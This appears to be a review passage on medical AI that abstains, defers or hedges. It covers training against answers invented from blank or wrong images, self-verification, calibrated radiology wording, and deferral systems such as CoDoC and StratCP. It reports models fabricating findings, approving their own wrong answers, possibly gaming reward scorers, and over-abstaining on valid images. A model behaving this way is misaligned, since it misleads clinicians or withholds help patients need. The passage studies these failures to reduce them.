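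In the follow-up, Zafar and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the model a bonus reward whenever its answer changed after they swapped the image for a similar one with a different correct answer. The bonus never rewarded declining to answer. Accuracy rose by 6.7 points over the original model, although some of the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks. The model also became less likely to be wrong with the real image and right with the altered one. However, it kept the same answer 70% of the time when the image was altered, compared with 52% for the original model.

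### Training on blank and wrong images

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) reward declining directly and make it depend on the image rather than on the model's chance of being right. They call their method TIDE, for Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence.

In ordinary training, a model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it, by exactly the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q). This is how much the image (V) reveals about the answer (A) to someone who already knows the question (Q).

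Learning to read X-rays can reduce a model's training loss very little when the condition is rare. Suppose every training question asks whether a wrist is broken, and 3% of the wrists are. A model that ignores the X-rays and always gives "fracture" a probability of 3% has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.135. A perfect reader would have a loss of zero, so learning to read the X-rays can reduce the loss by at most 0.135. If half of the wrists were broken, the possible reduction would be 0.693, about five times as much.

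Ordinary training also contains no blank or mismatched images, so the loss does not constrain how a model responds to them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had the image that usually goes with the question. People tend to collect medical images because they show something noteworthy, so that image would often be abnormal. This would explain why Asadi and colleagues found that invented findings leaned towards disease, but it is an assumption about what models do, which the mathematics does not prove.

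#### The contrast stage

TIDE first trains the part of the model that connects the image to the language model, by contrasting the right image for a question with wrong ones. In the theoretical version, each image gets a score for how much more likely it makes the correct answer than a blank image does, and the loss falls as the right image's score rises above the others. A model that ignores images gives them all the same score, so with five candidates its loss is log 5 (about 1.61), no better than picking at random. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if images carry any information about the answers, no model that ignores images can minimise the ordinary loss and the contrast loss together.

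The main experiments used a contrast that the proof does not cover. It measures how well each image matches the question, without using the answer. Training with the version that the proof does cover left the mirage rate close to its original level.

#### The declining stage

A contrast between images cannot teach a model what to write when none of the images is right. TIDE's other stage therefore presents each of 3,000 training questions four times, each time with a different image and a set response. The table lists these responses and the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

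| Image shown with the question | Response the model learns | Error counted | Before TIDE | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The correct answer | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |
| Blank | The image is blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | The image does not show what the question asks about | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Wrong, from another domain | The image does not show what the question asks about | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |

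The test used 1,000 new questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, tissue slides, documents and video frames. GPT-5.5 judged each response using a caption of the image the model had received. A response to a blank or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it acknowledged the problem or described what the wrong image actually showed.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten models, some more than once, producing 15 trained versions. Across the three kinds of invalid image, mirage rates ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% for the original models and from 2.9% to 18.1% for the trained versions. The true rates are probably lower, both before and after training, because human reviewers agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage labels.

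The remaining errors are mostly on wrong images from the same domain, where Qwen's average error rate fell by only about a third. These are also the hardest cases for people. Two reviewers disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to these images, compared with 13 of 140 for blank images. A model can learn to notice that a chest X-ray cannot answer a question about a colon, but for a mix-up between two patients' wrist X-rays, checking the name on the file should work better than more training.

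#### What drives the improvement

When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen on valid images alone, its mirage rate on their development questions rose from 44.7% to 96.4%. This is strong evidence that ordinary training favours guessing, because the only change was more training in answering. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images but left the rate on wrong images above 90%. When the model was trained to decline questions that valid images could not answer, the mirage rate was still 77.3%.

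Training on all four kinds of input reduced it to 6.1%, and wrong images picked at random worked as well as carefully matched ones. A developer could therefore add this kind of training with little effort by shuffling images it already has.

Those experiments used only the declining stage, and it is unclear how much the contrast stage adds. By itself, the contrast stage raised Qwen's mirage rate on the main test from 45.0% to 72.6%. In another experiment, the researchers used only the declining stage and left one domain out of training at a time. The average mirage rate on the omitted domains was 9.0%, compared with 8.5% for the full recipe trained on all ten domains.

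The declining stage may also help with degraded images, although its training included none. As the researchers blurred valid images, the model's abstention rate rose from 22% to 75%. The rate should rise with blur, but the researchers did not check at what point the blur removed the evidence needed to answer.

#### The cost in false abstentions

Qwen's false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% over its four training runs, which differed only in their random starting point. The runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. One version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

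Even at the average rate, false abstentions could add more loss than TIDE prevents in a clinic where most images are fine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests come with a blank or wrong image, in the same mix as in the test. At Qwen's average rates, TIDE would prevent about 36 mirages and add about 1,200 false abstentions. If a review has a loss of 0.5 and a missed fracture a loss of 10, as in the earlier wrist example, the extra reviews would add about 600 to the total loss. Preventing the mirages would reduce it by at most 360, if every one of them would have hidden a fracture.

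Developers can adjust this balance after training by making the first word of the declining response less likely. In one run, this reduced false abstentions from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

### Rewarding a useful refusal

TIDE's response to a wrong image gives the user some idea of what to fix. For an incomplete case history, a useful refusal has to name the missing item. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small text-only model to do this, using rewards that depend on whether the question has an answer.

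| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | Not possible | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also names what is missing |

A second language model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. The model also gets a point for correct formatting, whatever it answers.

This reward treats missing evidence differently from ordinary uncertainty. If the model estimates no chance that something is missing, guessing is better than declining, however uncertain the answer, because a wrong answer earns 0 and declining loses 1. If the model would have a 50% chance of being right on an answerable question, declining has the higher expected reward only when the estimated chance that something is missing is above 60%, provided the model can name the missing item, or above 83% if it can't. Encouraging guesses on answerable questions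 would be dangerous in medicine without a separate penalty for wrong answers.

On a test of about 2,900 questions, the model declined 68.1% of the unanswerable ones, up from 9.4% before training, and correctly named what was missing in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52.2% and correctly named what was missing in 46.5%. False abstentions rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions improved from 48.8% to 57.2%.

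Liang and colleagues present this as a gain with little downside, but their comparison suggests a larger downside. When the same training left out unanswerable questions, the model reached 67.5% accuracy with almost no false abstentions, though it declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions. The reward for naming the missing item also contributed less than one might expect from the design. Removing that reward lowered the rate of correct explanations from 55.1% to 50.2%, while skipping the earlier training on worked examples lowered the rate to 8.5%.

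Abstain-R1's reinforcement learning used mathematics problems, and its worked examples included some written medical questions, but it was not trained on medical images. A model that can detect an undefined variable in an equation may not detect that a wrist examination has only one view.

#### Medical training that rewards requests

Little training of medical AI rewards models for requesting useful information, and the main examples involve language models rather than models that read images. *ProMed* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward informative questions during a written consultation, and accounts for how the value of one fact can depend on the others. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) rewards the model for requesting examinations that fit the diseases under consideration, as well as for a correct diagnosis.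 A more capable language model scores the fit, so the trained model may learn to request examinations that score highly, whether or not they would change the diagnosis.

Neither reward has a term for deferring to a clinician. The learning-to-defer methods described earlier do train models to defer, but they need records of how clinicians performed on the same cases. A reward for requesting a retake would need records of whether the second image was better. A clinic could collect these by keeping each rejected image with its replacement.

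### Safeguards added after training

A hospital that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a check. The simplest check is an instruction, though this can make the model decline valid images. When Ahmed and colleagues told the untrained Qwen model to abstain if the image did not support an answer, its mirage rate fell to 7.0%, but it declined 38.0% of valid images. When they asked it to decide first whether the image supported the question, the mirage rate fell to 0.8%, but false abstentions rose to 71.4%.

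#### Mirage detectors

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether the image and the question belong together before the system releases an answer. The detector is built from CLIP, an existing model that measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP processes an image in a series of layers, and at each layer the detector finds the ten patches that best match the question. The match tends to grow stronger in the later layers when the image is relevant, and stays weak or irregular when the image is blank or unrelated.

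On questions from ten domains, 14 vision-language models had mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%, and the detector reduced the rate to 7.5%. Miah and colleagues divide by all inputs, including the quarter that were valid, so these figures are not comparable with TIDE's. A model that answered everything would score 75%, and a rate of 7.5% means the detector let through 10% of the invalid inputs. A fuller version, which also uses the vision-language model's own assessment, let through 8% to 10% of them and added only 6.5% to the running time.

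On Qwen, the best detectors matched TIDE at stopping mirages, with a similar rate of false abstention, but the TIDE-trained model gave more correct answers on valid images (45%, compared with 38% and 40% for two detectors). A detector can only block an answer, whereas training can also change it. Before training, Qwen had the lowest mirage rate of the models tested. Across 13 trained versions, at equal false abstention, TIDE had clearly fewer mirages on nine, and one detector had clearly fewer on one.

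#### Steering internal features

Another approach changes the model's internal activity while it processes the question. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity down into many separate features, to find the features that were active when a model correctly abstained and those that were active when it correctly answered. They then strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering features, mainly on inputs where the abstention features were already active.

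Steering brought modest gains on ordinary photographs. The model recognised 50.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 33.2%, but its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. Steering helped when the question did not fit the image, but it worked less well than a simple confidence threshold when the only problem was that the correct option was missing from the list. In medicine, the correct option could be missing when a patient has a disease that the program was never designed to report. Hasanov and colleagues did not test medical images.

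#### Counterfactual checks

A system can also test whether an answer depends on the image by changing the input and comparing the responses. Asadi and colleagues describe a cardiac system made of several models, in which a coordinating program compares each model's response with its responses to altered inputs, reworded questions and no image. If the response is much the same without the image, the program treats it as a possible mirage. They report that this reduced the system's mirage rate to zero while preserving its diagnostic accuracy, even though the individual models had mirage rates similar to those of leading general models.

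This is the best result of any safeguard here, but it comes from a single system in one specialty. A simpler version that compared only final answers could easily block good ones. If a program defaults to "no fracture" when it has no X-ray, its correct report on a healthy wrist will match that default. The check would also have to compare something more specific, such as the detailed findings or the probability of each diagnosis.

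#### Self-verification

Asking the model to check its own answer is easier still, but it works poorly. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, which answered medical image questions from five datasets and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept a wrong answer of their own than one from another model, although they were not told which model had written it.

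Some obvious repairs failed. When the models solved the question again without seeing the first answer, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79.0% of cases. After five rounds of checking and revising with the verdicts as feedback, at most 5.9% of the initially wrong answers had been corrected. Between 67% and 96%, depending on the dataset, were still wrong, and the model approved them.

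Jin and colleagues got better results by giving the model something specific to look for. Their method, MirageCheck, has the model produce a rival to its original answer and identify a visible difference between the two. For a wrist, that might be whether a dark line reaches the edge of the bone. A fresh copy of the model then checks the image for that feature without seeing either answer, and the system keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers less often than the best method that hides the original answer, by 14.6 percentage points.

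But the new observation still comes from the same model, and a model that describes findings in a blank image could also falsely report the dark line. MirageCheck would still need a separate check that the image is usable.

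## Hedged wording in radiology reports

Instead of giving a firm answer or declining, a diagnostic program can hedge, as radiologists often do. Cautious sentences in a chest X-ray report can look alike whether they express doubt about a finding or describe a limit of the image. "Possible pneumonia" means the radiologist saw something that could be an infection. "Lung bases difficult to assess" means the image does not show the bottom of the lungs well enough for anyone to tell what is there.

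"Possible pneumonia" leaves the doctor who ordered the X-ray with several reasonable next steps, such as antibiotics, a blood test, a CT scan or waiting. The choice depends on how likely pneumonia is, which "possible" doesn't specify. "Lung bases difficult to assess" gives clearer guidance. The X-ray hasn't changed the chance of disease in that area, so the doctor should rely on the examination and history, and get a better image if the answer matters. The wording is more useful if it includes why the area is hard to assess. A patient who took too shallow a breath can repeat the X-ray, but if fluid is hiding the lung, a CT scan may be better.

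The same applies to the woman with the sore wrist. Reporting a "possible fracture" from the blurred image would probably make her doctor more worried for no good reason. If the report instead says that blur hides the end of the radius, the doctor knows to order a retake.

### Ranking the phrases

Researchers who turn old reports into training data have to interpret both kinds of sentence. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (Rabaey, Moon and colleagues, 2025) draws on 1,473 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists hedged 2,066 findings. The team used a language model to extract the words that expressed doubt, and kept the 42 phrases it extracted at least ten times. The most common were "or" (373 times), "likely" (239) and "may" (215).

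The researchers found "difficult to assess" 11 times but removed the phrase because it relates more to visual limitations than to uncertainty. That makes sense, since the phrase doesn't fit on a scale from "certainly absent" to "certainly present". However, they still assigned a probability to all 2,066 findings, apparently including those 11, which treats the 11 as if the radiologist had seen the area clearly and been unsure. They also kept "difficult to exclude", which can describe a limit of the image. In one of their examples, the radiologist sees no large abnormality but finds small collections of fluid around the lungs "difficult to exclude".

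Four language models compared every pair of phrases ten times, in different example sentences, and each time chose the sentence that expressed more certainty that the finding was present. TrueSkill, a rating system from competitive gaming, converted the results into scores that ranked the phrases. Six medical experts then judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with the ranking 78% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual agreement ranged from 66% for a general practitioner to 86% for an internist.

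Two radiologists rated the phrases at the ends of the ranking, putting "less likely" at 17% and "most likely" at 84%, and Rabaey and colleagues fitted a curve between these ratings. On this scale, the hedged mentions of pneumonia ranged from 10% to 87%. The radiologists who wrote the reports hedged 214 of 439 mentions of pneumonia, but only 11 of 908 mentions of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall).

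### Comparing the phrases with outcomes

These probabilities describe how certain a sentence sounds, which may differ from how often the disease is present. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*. They represented each phrase as a spread of probabilities, because people use "likely" for a range of chances and disagree about where the range lies. They fitted beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1) to a survey of how radiologists interpret each phrase. The curve for "maybe", for example, could be a hump centred on 50%.

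The usual measure of calibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gaps between each bin's confidence and the share of its predictions that came true, giving fuller bins more weight. Wang and colleagues instead divide each report among several bins, according to how much of the phrase's curve falls in each.

A phrase can count as miscalibrated just because it is vague. Suppose radiologists use only the phrase "likely", and it covers probabilities from 60% to 100% evenly. With bins ten points wide, each report is split equally among four bins, centred on 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. If 70% of the patients have the disease, the bin centres are off by 5, 5, 15 and 25 points, and the calibration error is their average, 12.5 points. Even if 80% have it, which is the middle of the range, the error is 10 points.

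Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 2,662 pairs of reports from a Boston hospital. They treated the chest X-ray report in each pair as the prediction and the matching CT report as the answer, because CT shows more detail. Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used words like "possibly", meaning that the disease was present more often than the word implied, and overconfident when they used "likely". They were also generally underconfident about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists favoured different words, such as "may" for one and "likely" for another.

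Labelling errors could explain part of this pattern. A language model extracted the diagnoses from the reports, and it was slightly less accurate on the CT reports. If it got 10% of the CT answers wrong at random, a true disease rate of 5% would look like 14%, and a true rate of 90% would look like 82%. Radiologists would then seem underconfident at the low end and overconfident at the high end even if they were perfectly calibrated. The study also covers only patients who had both scans, and they may have been harder to diagnose than most.

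#### Replacing one phrase with another

Radiologists would find it hard to follow advice to be 12 points less confident, so the method recommends different words. It calculates how much the calibration error would change if radiologists replaced each phrase with each of the others. It then uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about moving quantities most efficiently, to find the best overall set of replacements. A replacement can be partial, such as changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "may". The method also penalises plans that greatly change how often each phrase appears.

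For pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), the method recommended replacing both "present" and "likely" with "may". This improved calibration, but a doctor could no longer tell the cases the radiologist had been sure about from those that were only likely. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off, and they have not tested whether radiologists could change their wording in practice.

They also tested language models from 2024 on general-knowledge questions without images. On science exam questions, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.07 when it chose from a list of phrases and 0.18 when it gave a number. On questions about common misconceptions, the errors were 0.22 and 0.52. Remapping the phrases reduced the error on the misconception questions from 0.22 to 0.10 but did not help on the science questions. Some models may therefore express confidence more accurately in words than in numbers,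 though this might not hold for medical images.

### Teaching report generators to hedge

Some AI systems draft the whole radiology report, and the simplest way to train them to hedge is to have them imitate radiologists. But when a radiologist writes "likely", the word reflects what that radiologist could see, and the model's confidence about the same image may be higher or lower.

*CURV*, a system for chest X-ray reports, was rewarded in training partly for how well it expressed uncertainty. *UR2-MLLM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses hedging as a signal to look at the image again. This model first learned to link hedged phrases to regions of the X-ray. It then trained on about 1,900 worked examples, most of which showed how to mark an uncertain region, re-examine it and continue. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded the correct format, accurate diagnoses,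 coherent reasoning and marked regions that matched the text. None of these rewards directly measured whether a hedge was justified.

The model overused a few hedges. In their reports, the radiologists used "likely" more than any other hedge, and used "appears" about 2.0 times per thousand words. The model used "appears" 4.3 times per thousand words after the worked examples and 8.1 times after reinforcement learning. Its use of "suggestive of" rose to nearly ten times the radiologists' rate.

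The worked examples probably started the increase in hedged wording. Another language model created them by rewriting sentences so that each contained at least one hedge from a list of 12. Some of the increase may also come from the model's written reasoning, which ordinary radiology reports do not include.

The hedges also may not have identified uncertain images well. After the worked examples, the model took a second look at 25.5% of all the test X-rays and at 25.6% of those that needed one, so it was choosing almost at random. Reinforcement learning raised these figures to 51.6% and 64.3%, making the model only somewhat more selective.

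A model can even hedge a finding it has invented. In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, the model's reasoning described a mass on the left side that "appears to be consistent with a tumor". The radiologist's report mentioned no mass. After a second look, the model rejected the tumour finding, but its reasoning still mentioned a concern about lung cancer. The final report left all of this out.

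#### Confidence in the model's own text

A model can learn to estimate whether its own text is correct instead of copying radiologists' doubt. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) trained MedGemma to add a confidence score from 0 to 10, using a reward that is highest on average when the score matches the chance of being right. This reduced the calibration error from 0.64 to 0.11 for whole reports and from 0.44 to 0.24 for single sentences.

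The sentence scores were still weak at separating correct sentences from incorrect ones. Given one of each, the model scored the correct one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of all 6,317 sentences, 42% matched the radiologist's report, while 64% of the 53 sentences with the top score did.

Deleting every sentence that scored below 8 would remove about 2,730 unsupported sentences but also about 1,480 supported ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of removing them. This is a good argument for hedging, because a doctor can check a doubtful statement only if it stays in the report.

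### How readers respond to hedges

People respond to hedges, but the wording matters. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 members of the public eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an AI system that was right on half of the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for participants who saw its answers without hedges. The group that saw hedges also answered more questions correctly (72.8%, compared with 63.9%).

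Participants who had no AI scored 74.2%, so the hedges mainly undid the harm from an unreliable system. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same hedges could lead people to reject correct answers.

Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had smaller overall effects that were not statistically significant. This is a concern for radiology, where most hedges are impersonal. Participants did notice the hedges, agreeing with 71% of hedged answers and 85% of unhedged ones. The overall effect may have been small because hedging some answers made the rest seem more trustworthy.

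Showing uncertainty can also discourage people from checking an AI's answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 participants similar questions but displayed the AI's uncertainty as scores or coloured highlights. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with the AI. Showing an uncertainty score for each reasoning step made participants less likely to search the internet or follow the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

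Both experiments tested the public, and doctors may respond differently because they read hedged reports every day. *Communication in radiology* compared how radiologists and referring doctors at a cancer centre ranked such phrases. The average for "suggestive of" was 7.8 among radiologists and 7.6 among referring doctors. But individual rankings varied widely, so a patient's radiologist and doctor may still interpret the same phrase differently.

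### When a hedge helps the reader

A rule that allowed only firm answers or abstention would discard nearly half of the mentions of pneumonia in the reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, including some where the radiologist considered pneumonia very likely. Professional standards also call for tentative diagnoses. According to *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026), the UK's Royal College of Radiologists expects every report that describes an abnormality to offer a likely diagnosis.

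But the reader has to know roughly how much doubt a hedge expresses. In the earlier wrist example, the best response depended on the probability of a fracture, and "possible fracture" could mean a 2%, 20% or 70% chance. A well-calibrated number would help, and a fixed scale might too. *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis* cites a study of suspected appendicitis in which radiologists' certainty scores correlated strongly with laboratory results after surgery.

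Hedging can also serve the radiologist more than the reader. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* lists real diagnostic doubt and fear of legal trouble among the reasons for hedging. "Pneumonia cannot be excluded" would be true even if the image were completely black, so it can protect the radiologist from blame for a missed finding while giving the doctor no information. A report generator could learn the same habit if its developers never penalise hedges.

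Some of this doubt is avoidable. McCoubrie notes that a clear account of the patient's condition lets radiologists hedge less. An AI system that receives a scan without a history could therefore ask for one before it writes "possible".

A certainty scale also needs a separate entry for areas the image does not show well enough to judge. Without one, a middle score could mean a clear image with an ambiguous shadow or an image too poor to judge. Leaving the area out of the report is no better, since McCoubrie cites a survey in which half of the referring doctors believed that if a report did not mention a feature, the radiologist might not have looked at it.

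## Selective prediction and deferral tested on past cases

Researchers can test a deferral rule cheaply on old records. For each past case, they need the program's score, the opinion a clinician gave at the time, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or later follow-up. They count the program's answer when the rule lets it answer and the clinician's recorded opinion when the rule defers. Comparing these answers with the true diagnoses shows how accurate the combination would have been, and the number of deferred cases shows how much work it would have left for clinicians.

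Testing rules for when an AI should abstain or defer on past cases puts no patient at risk, and researchers can try hundreds of rules on the same records. They need to choose a rule on one set of cases and measure it on another, because the rule that scores best out of hundreds probably does so partly by luck.

Tests on past cases often exclude inputs that cannot support an answer. The mammogram study described next used only examinations with all four standard views, and the tuberculosis study after it excluded people without a valid chest X-ray. These tests therefore mainly measure how well a deferral rule handles usable images for which the program's prediction is uncertain.

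### Referring uncertain mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. Their program gives each examination a score between 0 and 1. It treats scores below a lower threshold as normal and scores above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. In the main setting, the program wrongly cleared 3% of cancers in the development data and wrongly flagged 2% of normal examinations.

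The table gives results for two sites that contributed no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations the program correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Program alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
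| Referral, set to save the most work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The program was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but in the main setting the two combined were more accurate than either alone. This was possible because the program was more accurate than radiologists on the cases where it was most confident. It also flagged as suspicious some cancers that one radiologist had missed and the second had found.

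The records contained only cancers detected at screening, so the sensitivities are relative to what two radiologists found together. Other cancers are found between screening rounds, and the study cannot show how many of those the program would have caught or wrongly cleared. Vara, which makes the program, funded the study and employed several of its authors, but the other authors controlled the data.

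The calculation also assumes that radiologists accept every confident result, but Leibig and colleagues propose giving them a prefilled normal report, or a warning if they are about to clear a mammogram that the program has flagged as suspicious. They point out that radiologists would improve the results further by correcting the program's mistakes. However, radiologists could also dismiss correct warnings. The PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, later examined AI in everyday German screening.

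### Learning when to trust the clinician

Two thresholds on a confidence scale don't account for how accurate the clinician is at each score. CoDoC, a system from Google, learns this from past cases. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023. CoDoC learns from the score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, and never processes the image, so a hospital can add it to a finished program from any company.

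For each part of the score range, CoDoC compares what deferring would gain with what it would lose. Suppose a program flags mammograms that score above 0.5, and the past cases include 400 women with cancer and 10,000 without. Of these, 40 women with cancer and 500 without scored between 0.4 and 0.5. The program would clear them all, while the radiologist caught 30 of the 40 cancers and wrongly recalled 50 of the 500 healthy women for more tests. Deferring these cases would raise sensitivity by 7.5 percentage points (30/400) and lower specificity by 0.5 points (50/10,000), so CoDoC should defer them unless a point of specificity is worth more than 15 points of sensitivity.

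Now suppose that two women with cancer and 6,000 healthy women score below 0.1, and that the radiologist caught one of the cancers and recalled 300 of the healthy women. Deferring to the radiologist would raise sensitivity by 0.25 percentage points and lower specificity by 3, so if the two are weighted equally, the program should answer rather than defer.

When the past cases include few cancers, one patient can move the edge of the deferral range. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing the scores into curves before comparing them. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets, but it helped on an American set with only 26 cancers to learn from.

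#### Breast cancer

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English centres, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third opinion can settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9% and sensitivity stayed about the same (68.3%, compared with 67.6%). The number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. In their abstract, the researchers report a 25% reduction in false positives, but these specificities imply about 20%.

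The sensitivities are much lower than in the German study because the English records cover every cancer confirmed within 39 months, including those both radiologists missed. The English figures are therefore a more complete measure of the cancers the program would have cleared by mistake.

#### Tuberculosis

The tuberculosis evaluation used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Everyone had also taken Xpert, a genetic test of sputum whose result was treated as the correct answer. Five commercial programs had scored the X-rays, and radiologists had read them independently. For three of the programs, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% compared with the program alone, with almost the same sensitivity. This required a radiologist to read roughly one X-ray in every three or four.

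Three of the five programs improved by deferring some cases to the radiologists, even though all five were more accurate than the radiologists overall. This can happen when the program and the radiologists make mistakes on different patients and the program's score gives some indication of which ones.

The two best programs gained nothing from CoDoC. To find out whether a better rule could have helped, Dvijotham and colleagues gave CoDoC up to ten separate deferral ranges and trained it on the test cases. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the programs alone, so no rule based only on their scores could have helped much. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system.

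#### Later work

Later studies of old mammograms also found large reductions in workload. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* reports that every simulated arrangement cut the number of readings by about half. But in the similar studies it reviews, sensitivity for cancer ranged from below to above that of two radiologists, so a hospital cannot assume that CoDoC's results in England will carry over to another program and threshold.

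CoDoC also offers no guaranteed limit on errors, and developers of later systems have tried to add one. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes a system that uses conformal prediction to distinguish two types of lung cancer on tissue slides and abstains when the prediction set contains both. The prediction sets met their coverage targets on two archives of slides. But Mehrtens and colleagues warned that such a target applies to all patients taken together, and the error rate among those who get a single diagnosis can be higher.

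### Acting within an error budget

StratCP, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard, limits errors among the patients for whom it recommends acting. It works in two stages on top of an existing model.

In the first stage, StratCP compares each patient's score with the scores of past patients with known diagnoses to measure how unusual such a high score would be if the prediction were wrong. It then selects the largest group it can while keeping the expected share of wrong predictions within a set limit, such as 5%. With that limit, no more than about two of every 40 selected patients should have a wrong prediction, on average.

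In the second stage, StratCP gives each remaining patient a set of possible diagnoses to guide further tests. These patients are harder to diagnose than average, and a set calibrated on everyone could be too small for them, so StratCP calibrates the sets only on past patients it would also have deferred. It can also favour sets whose diagnoses lead to similar care, such as neighbouring tumour grades, while keeping the guarantee.

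Zitnik Lab tested StratCP on glioma, a group of brain tumours. One task was to predict from an ordinary stained tissue slide whether the tumour had a mutation in the IDH genes, which helps determine the type of glioma and normally takes a laboratory test to find. With the error limit set at 5%, 4.6% of StratCP's positive calls were wrong. When the researchers used standard conformal prediction and acted on every prediction set that contained a single answer, 9.6% were wrong.

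Another task was to identify patients likely to survive at least 18 months. Of the patients StratCP selected, 95.4% survived that long, compared with 77.7% of those selected by a simpler rule that used the model's top prediction. StratCP selected 36.6 patients on average, compared with 2.1 for standard conformal prediction.

In *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik project that diagnosing a common type of glioblastoma from the slide alone would save 8.7 days of laboratory time and $1,650 per case, but they leave prospective trials to future work. In 2026, the Zitnik Lab extended StratCP to predictions from health records, where gains were largest for rarer and more serious outcomes.

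*Hetairos is a histology based artificial intelligence model* describes a brain-tumour program that has been evaluated prospectively in routine diagnosis. It chooses among 102 tumour types and made high-confidence predictions in 50% to 70% of cases. Its highest-rated predictions were right 87% of the time. That is impressive for so many types, but a 13% error rate would be well over StratCP's 5% budget, so a doctor cannot judge from "high confidence" alone whether it is safe to skip a laboratory test.

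Like other conformal guarantees, StratCP's may no longer hold when the patients or the slide scanner change.

### When the population or equipment changes

Deferral is most useful at a new hospital, where a program is likely to make more mistakes but its confidence scores can also become less reliable. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images* (2023), Srivastava, Patel and colleagues trained a program to detect diabetic eye disease in American retinal photographs and tested it on photographs from India. The program referred its least certain cases first, so the remaining cases should have become easier.

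The measure was AUROC, the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The AUROC was 0.94 when the program answered every case. On the cases it kept, the AUROC fell to 0.91 when it referred the least certain half and to 0.82 when it referred 70%. On American photographs, however, referral improved the results.

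The cause was a group of healthy eyes from Indian patients that the program classified as diseased with high confidence. It therefore kept these cases and referred others that it would have classified correctly. The two sets of photographs differed in the patients, the cameras, the image quality and how common disease was, so the study cannot show which difference mattered most.

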